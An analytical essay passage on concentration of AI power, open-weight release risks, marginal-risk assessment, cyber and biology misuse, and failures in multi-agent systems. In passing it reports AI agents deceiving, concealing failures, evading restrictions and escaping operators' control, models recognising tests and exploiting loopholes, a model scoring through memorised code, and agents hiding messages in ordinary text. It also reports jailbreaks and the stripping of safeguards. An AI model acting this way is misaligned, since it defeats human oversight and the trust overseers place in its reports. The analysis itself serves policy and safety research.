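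Open weights do even less to equalize the number of copies each group can run. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so one working copy needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. A university with 36 such chips could run two copies. A company with 350,000, the number Meta planned to use for its later Llama models, could run about 19,000 copies of the same model, nearly 10,000 times as many.

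Two copies of a model are enough for some purposes. A newspaper could use them to check a government's claims, and a hospital could use them to keep treating patients after a supplier cut off its access. But they could not match a hostile company that was searching millions of computers for weaknesses or running thousands of research projects at once. Open weights therefore reduce an owner's power to refuse access, but do little to reduce the power that comes from owning most of the chips and data centres. To limit that second power, governments would have to spread the computing power too, or legally restrict how its owners use it.

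The Fable 5 shutdown also suggests that governments, as well as companies, hold power over AI. Lutnick needed only one letter to take away a model that Anthropic owned and wanted to sell. A law-abiding government can use this power to restrain a dangerous company, but the power is also available to a government that wants to escape the law. Such a government would find it easier to command three companies than thousands of organisations with their own chips and copies of the models.

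### Central inspection and repair

Supporters of a concentrated market can reply that a few well-secured suppliers are easier to protect, inspect and repair. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, to recognise the jailbreak. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 came back with the new classifier in place, so customers did not have to install anything. If thousands of organisations had been running their own copies, many would never have installed the classifier.

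The same central control spread the repair's side effects. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Thousands of programmers may have used Fable 5 for work unrelated to the jailbreak, and the stricter classifier applied to all of them.

Inspection has limits too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An inspector with only three suppliers to watch can study each one closely, but a dangerous ability the inspector misses will reach a third of the market or more.

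The reply is strongest when people care about average harm. Suppose every supplier has one serious fault a year, which a large supplier repairs in two days and each of ten smaller ones repairs in five. Customers of the large supplier are exposed for two days a year and customers of the small ones for five, so concentration looks better on average. But the large supplier's customers are all exposed on the same two days. If one hospital's AI system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, unless their systems have failed too.

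A shared model is also a more attractive target for attackers. Nagaraj and Lee show that the risk grows with the number of users if each one increases what an attacker can gain without making the attack harder. They conclude that monitoring and repair cannot remove the danger of irreversible harm, and that institutions should limit their dependence on any one model beforehand. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. But a bank can sometimes allow time for review by holding large payments for an hour. Where such a delay is possible, being able to repair one shared model quickly may be worth more than using several different models. An AI system that controls a power grid may have only seconds to act, so its operators have a stronger reason to pay for a backup built on a different model.

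## The risks of public weights and systems of many parts

Publishing a model's weights lets a company keep a backup copy and continue working if its supplier shuts down, but it also lets criminals download the same file, and nobody can take the weights back. People often confuse this risk with another, which is that components that work well alone may fail when combined. A company that uses only closed models can still face the second risk, and someone who downloads a single open model may never face it.

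### What a published model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, the harm a published model adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow. Criminals wrote malware long before language models existed, so the total harm people do with an open model is a poor measure of the harm its release caused.

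Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with existing tools. After an open model is released, they attempt more attacks, which would raise the total to 1,200 break-ins, but defenders use the same model to prevent 50. The marginal harm of the release is 150 break-ins, even if criminals used the model in 600, because most of those would have happened anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to name a specific threat, estimate the risk and the defences that would exist without the open model, and then look for evidence that the model increases the risk. They also ask researchers to consider how easily defences could adapt and to state their assumptions. When they applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not shown any increase in risk. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable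 for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easy to produce and which victims had few ways to defend against.

The judgement about software flaws was made when no public model could build a sophisticated attack by itself. Both that judgement and the list of what attackers can already get elsewhere need redoing with each generation of models. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026, when it showed that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Three months later it argued that a Chinese open model had added a great deal to what attackers could already get.

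### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released the model, GLM-5.3, in August. Zhipu had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting flaws, which Zhipu had not intended.

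Zhipu delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing and gave selected security partners early access. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on September 29, reports Anthropic's own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and offered it only to trusted defenders because it could build complete attacks without help. One test was ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that the British and American institutes had used on Kimi K3. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran a separate test on simulated networks.

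| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4% of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; Kimi K3: 0% |
| Attacks in several stages on a network (Irregular) | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

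The Chrome results are too close to show which model is better. The 410 attempts were probably ten tries at each of the 41 flaws, so GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws. The second row's result of four tasks to none is also weak evidence on its own.

Memorized code can also inflate such scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes another of Irregular's tests, in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that can recall the original program can spot the changes. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

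Anthropic's sessions with human researchers avoid part of this problem, because the model had to find flaws nobody had reported. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a session in which GLM-5.3 spent a day finding several unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. This took less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time and at a cost of $20.40. These sessions are better evidence of skill than the benchmarks, but they are weak evidence of what a beginner could do, because experts guided the models.

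People who download a model can remove its safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, even simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models. Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but a company can ensure that such systems are used only when the model runs on its own servers.

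### How much GLM-5.3 adds

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic says its own results broadly match CAISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on Epoch AI's own index. The claim that the model is unusually capable therefore has good independent support, but there is some disagreement about how close it is to the best models.

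Critics have focused on Anthropic's motives and on how new the result is. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that the company sells closed models and was considering a stock-market listing. It says the weak safeguards are unsurprising, since Hugging Face already hosts many open models without any, and adds that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. That requirement would exclude someone with only a laptop but not a criminal group that can rent chips, and the $20.40 attack used the smaller model.

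Neither estimate of the lag quite measures marginal risk, because CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted users could reach. An ordinary criminal could not get Mythos Preview and would otherwise have had to use a publicly sold closed model, with safeguards and a company monitoring the account. GLM-5.3 may therefore have helped such a criminal much more than a four-month lag suggests. It probably gave less help to an intelligence agency with its own experts and tools.

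Keeping weights closed doesn't prevent every accident. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, even though their weights were closed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that such agents had escaped their operators' control, as some at American companies had.

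### Testing before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to find the dangers before release. That means testing both the version it plans to publish and what other people could turn that version into. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Those versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI used this marginal risk to decide whether to release the model, and the rule worked because the company was willing to abide by the result.

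Safety testing has less effect when the developer can ignore the results. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They found that K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot kept to its release schedule, which was defensible because K3 did not complete any exploits in the Chrome test. But nothing in the arrangement would have stopped Moonshot from releasing a more dangerous model.

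Tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. The simulated network that K3 attacked had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there overstates what a model could do against a well-guarded company. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Bengio and colleagues describe. An open model's weights can't be recalled after release, so the estimate made beforehand has to be good enough for as long as copies exist.

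Many experts therefore prefer staged release, in which a model starts closed and is opened gradually as evidence of its safety grows, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Zhipu's two weeks were a short staged release that gave its partners a head start, but a software company that needs six weeks to fix the flaws in its software would have finished a month late.

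### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another defence is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents from the training data that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to check some of them more closely. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

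The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. They had to learn the subject almost from the beginning, whereas a model that refuses to share knowledge still has it in its weights.

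The protection fails if a user puts the dangerous information in the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it there. A search tool might supply it in the same way. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether someone could carry out an attack. Still, this is the most encouraging result so far for publishing weights safely, because it makes misuse harder without anyone having to monitor users.

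Filtering training data is less promising for cybersecurity. Attacking a browser takes much the same knowledge as repairing one, so a developer who filtered out everything useful to attackers would have a poor programming model. Zhipu reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its improvement came from later training. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented skills that the model gained later by practising. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and reports that the model still had strong cyber skills.

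### Modular training

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Modular training is meant to avoid that. The model learns a dangerous subject in a separate group of weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. The developer could keep the complete version for approved laboratories.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, tried a method of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*. On texts labelled as dangerous, training changes only the weights set aside for that subject. Once those weights have begun to store the subject, unlabelled texts about it tend to change them too, so the method can handle some documents that a filter would miss. The researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia, with biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then deleted the biology weights. Retraining the model to recover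 its knowledge of biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

Those experiments used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. Deleting weights also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in July, he mentioned later research by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI safety. In its post, Anthropic describes the methods only as possibly promising and gives no results, so they justify funding more research, but not publishing a dangerous model now.

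Developers have also tried to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model. *Media Monitor* cites a recent preprint that found no current method withstands every kind of tampering. A method that only raises the attacker's costs may still be useful. If removing a safeguard cost $1 million in computing instead of $100, few criminals would do it, though one who did could share the altered model with others.

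### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Nvidia and its allies argued in their letter that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. There is good evidence that capable models help defenders in cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, trusted organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in to its own systems when closed models refused. The researchers who used GLM-5.3 to find browser flaws reported them to the browser's maintainers.

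Defenders who search for flaws first may benefit even if attackers later get the same model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the model finds 80 of them. If the defenders repair all 80, attackers who run the model will mostly find flaws that have already been fixed. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a weakness when one checks another, but it helps defenders here because attackers will probably miss the same 20 flaws.

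However, this advantage depends on repairs. Finding 10,000 flaws protects people only if the flaws are fixed and people install the repaired programs. Attackers can study a repair to locate the original flaw, then target those who have not updated. Large software companies can act quickly, but a small hospital with old equipment may take years. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute warns that the narrowing gap between open and closed models leaves defenders less time, and that a release creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

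Project Glasswing is evidence for giving defenders access, a narrower claim than the letter's. Defenders gained from Mythos Preview because attackers did not have it yet. Open weights have a separate advantage for defenders no company would list as trusted partners, such as a volunteer who maintains a little-known program or a security team in a country that American firms do not serve.

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks that use open or closed models. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in real attacks, but that evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses, and these companies can see what happens on their own services. Someone using a downloaded model leaves no such record, so a lack of reported attacks with open models would be weak evidence that they are harmless. On present evidence, the best arrangement for cybersecurity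 is to give a wide group of defenders access to a new ability for some months before anyone releases it openly. It is still uncertain whether open access after that does more good than harm.

### Attack and defence in biology

Defenders have fewer of these advantages in biology. A vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software patch, and defenders cannot fix the human body's weaknesses in advance. If an open model let a small group make a dangerous virus, giving hospitals the same model would not prevent the first outbreak and might not help much with a second.

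It is uncertain whether models give that much help. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, giving some only the internet and others a language model as well. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups. This is the right design for measuring marginal risk, because it compares the model with what people already have. But the study used models that are now very old, and it tested planning rather than laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a reason for caution, though the companies had not necessarily observed such help.

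An attacker with a plan for a biological weapon still faces other obstacles. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, and laboratory skills take time to learn. These obstacles reduce the marginal risk of any model, open or closed, and they also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

The claim that openness favours defenders is therefore much weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Filtering seems to work better in biology, because a model can be very useful in most jobs without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. A developer could publish a strong programming model without that knowledge, but only if the developer were willing to leave it out.

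### Patchwork AGI

Tests of published weights examine one model at a time, and so do nearly all tests of closed models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that testing models individually could miss the arrival of general intelligence. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

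Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent in a group can write. One agent plans the work and sends another to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them, and the first puts the report together. If the group can find a suitable agent for almost any task, it becomes general. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, which he thought of mainly as a safer alternative to a general agent. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a way for a general agent to appear without anyone deciding to build one.

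They think this is likely because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies will buy cheaper specialized models and connect them. Each developer will test its own product, but nobody will be responsible for testing the network.

Even a willing tester would struggle to test every combination of agents, because twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of any size. If one developer updates its agent, about half of those million groups change.

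Results from real teams of AI agents give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues found that teams were much worse than a single agent at step-by-step planning, and with equal budgets a single agent usually does about as well as a group. A network of weak agents also needs something to divide the work and recognise bad answers, and anything that can do this for every task is already quite general. It seems more likely that the best single models will reach a given level of general ability first, and that networks will extend it.

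A network of models can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker, less careful one. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time at producing code with deliberate security flaws, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Both models would have passed separate safety tests. This is one of the few cases where the risks of public weights and of systems with many parts overlap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model from such a pair but not a downloaded one.

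### Failures between components

Most failures of combined systems will involve no attacker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with conflicting goals may harm one another, and agents may cooperate when people need them to compete.

In an experiment on the first kind, language models acted as drivers who had to make way for an ambulance. One model was trained on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. The training made each better at clearing the road in its own country, but together they failed in 77.5% of cases, compared with 5% for models without this training. A developer who tested either model alone would have found nothing wrong.

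Programs may cooperate in unwanted ways without any agreement to do so. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had begun to use pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. The programs may have learned that competitors responded quickly to price cuts, so that cutting prices brought no lasting gain.

Connected systems can also turn a small disturbance into a large one. Hammond and colleagues use the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 as a warning. A fund's program was selling 75,000 contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the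 fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered.

Each program followed its instructions, but the connection between them caused the failure because one program treated the others' activity as a sign that there were many buyers. Language-model agents can respond to a far wider range of signals than those programs could, so it will be harder to predict which connections matter.

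### Who is responsible

When several companies' products cause harm together, each company can reasonably blame the others. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 light bulbs. Its purchasing agent, which uses one company's model, another's harness and a third's catalogue tool, buys from a supplier's sales agent. The catalogue lists bulbs in boxes of ten at $20 a box. The model orders 1,000 boxes, and the firm receives 10,000 bulbs and a bill for $20,000.

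The catalogue was accurate, the harness sent the order correctly and the sales agent accepted a valid order. The model made the mistake, but its developer may answer that the tool should have shown the unit more clearly, or that the firm should have set a limit. If the model has open weights, its licence probably disclaims the developer's responsibility, and the firm may have altered the model since its release. Hammond and colleagues worry that when responsibility is divided among so many parties, none of them has enough reason to prevent the harm.

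Responsibility for a failure is easier to assign when a single supplier provides the whole system, though its contract may limit what it owes. Companies that combine products can agree beforehand who pays for which failures. To apply the agreement, they also need records of what each component sent and received. Such contracts are practical for a few companies that know one another, but much harder to arrange when AI agents choose their own partners from thousands of strangers.

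### Inspecting, limiting and replacing the parts

Supporters of modular systems reply that separate parts also make a system easier to control. In the purchasing example, the firm could have required a person to approve any order above $5,000. That rule takes one line of ordinary software and works regardless of how the model reached its decision. Developers can also let one agent read incoming email and another make payments, so that a fraudulent email reaches only an agent with no access to money.

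Separate components usually communicate in text, which people can record and read more easily than they can inspect the steps inside one large network. This advantage may not last. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 already had some ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Agents that train together might also develop shorthand that no person understands.

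The owner can also replace a faulty component, though the new one needs testing with the other parts, as the two drivers show. Opponents of open weights tend to overlook that a downloaded model stays exactly as it was when the company tested it, whereas the supplier of a closed model may change it at any time. A system built from fixed versions can keep its tested behaviour for years, although it will also keep any faults the tests missed.

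This reply is convincing for a system with one owner, such as a bank that connects five agents and can switch off any of them, but less so for a network that spans many companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another inside controlled markets, with verified identities, records of past behaviour, limits on what each agent may do and automatic stops when activity becomes abnormal. They would also have monitors watch for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable together. Whoever ran these markets would gain some of the central power that supporters of many components hoped to avoid. People running their own copies of open models could also stay outside the markets.

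The flash crash gives some support to the proposal, since the contracts stopped falling in price after a safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in them for five seconds. The pause broke the loop, and buyers returned. The pause was possible because every program had to trade through an exchange with the authority to stop them all, but agents that deal directly with one another across the internet have no such exchange.
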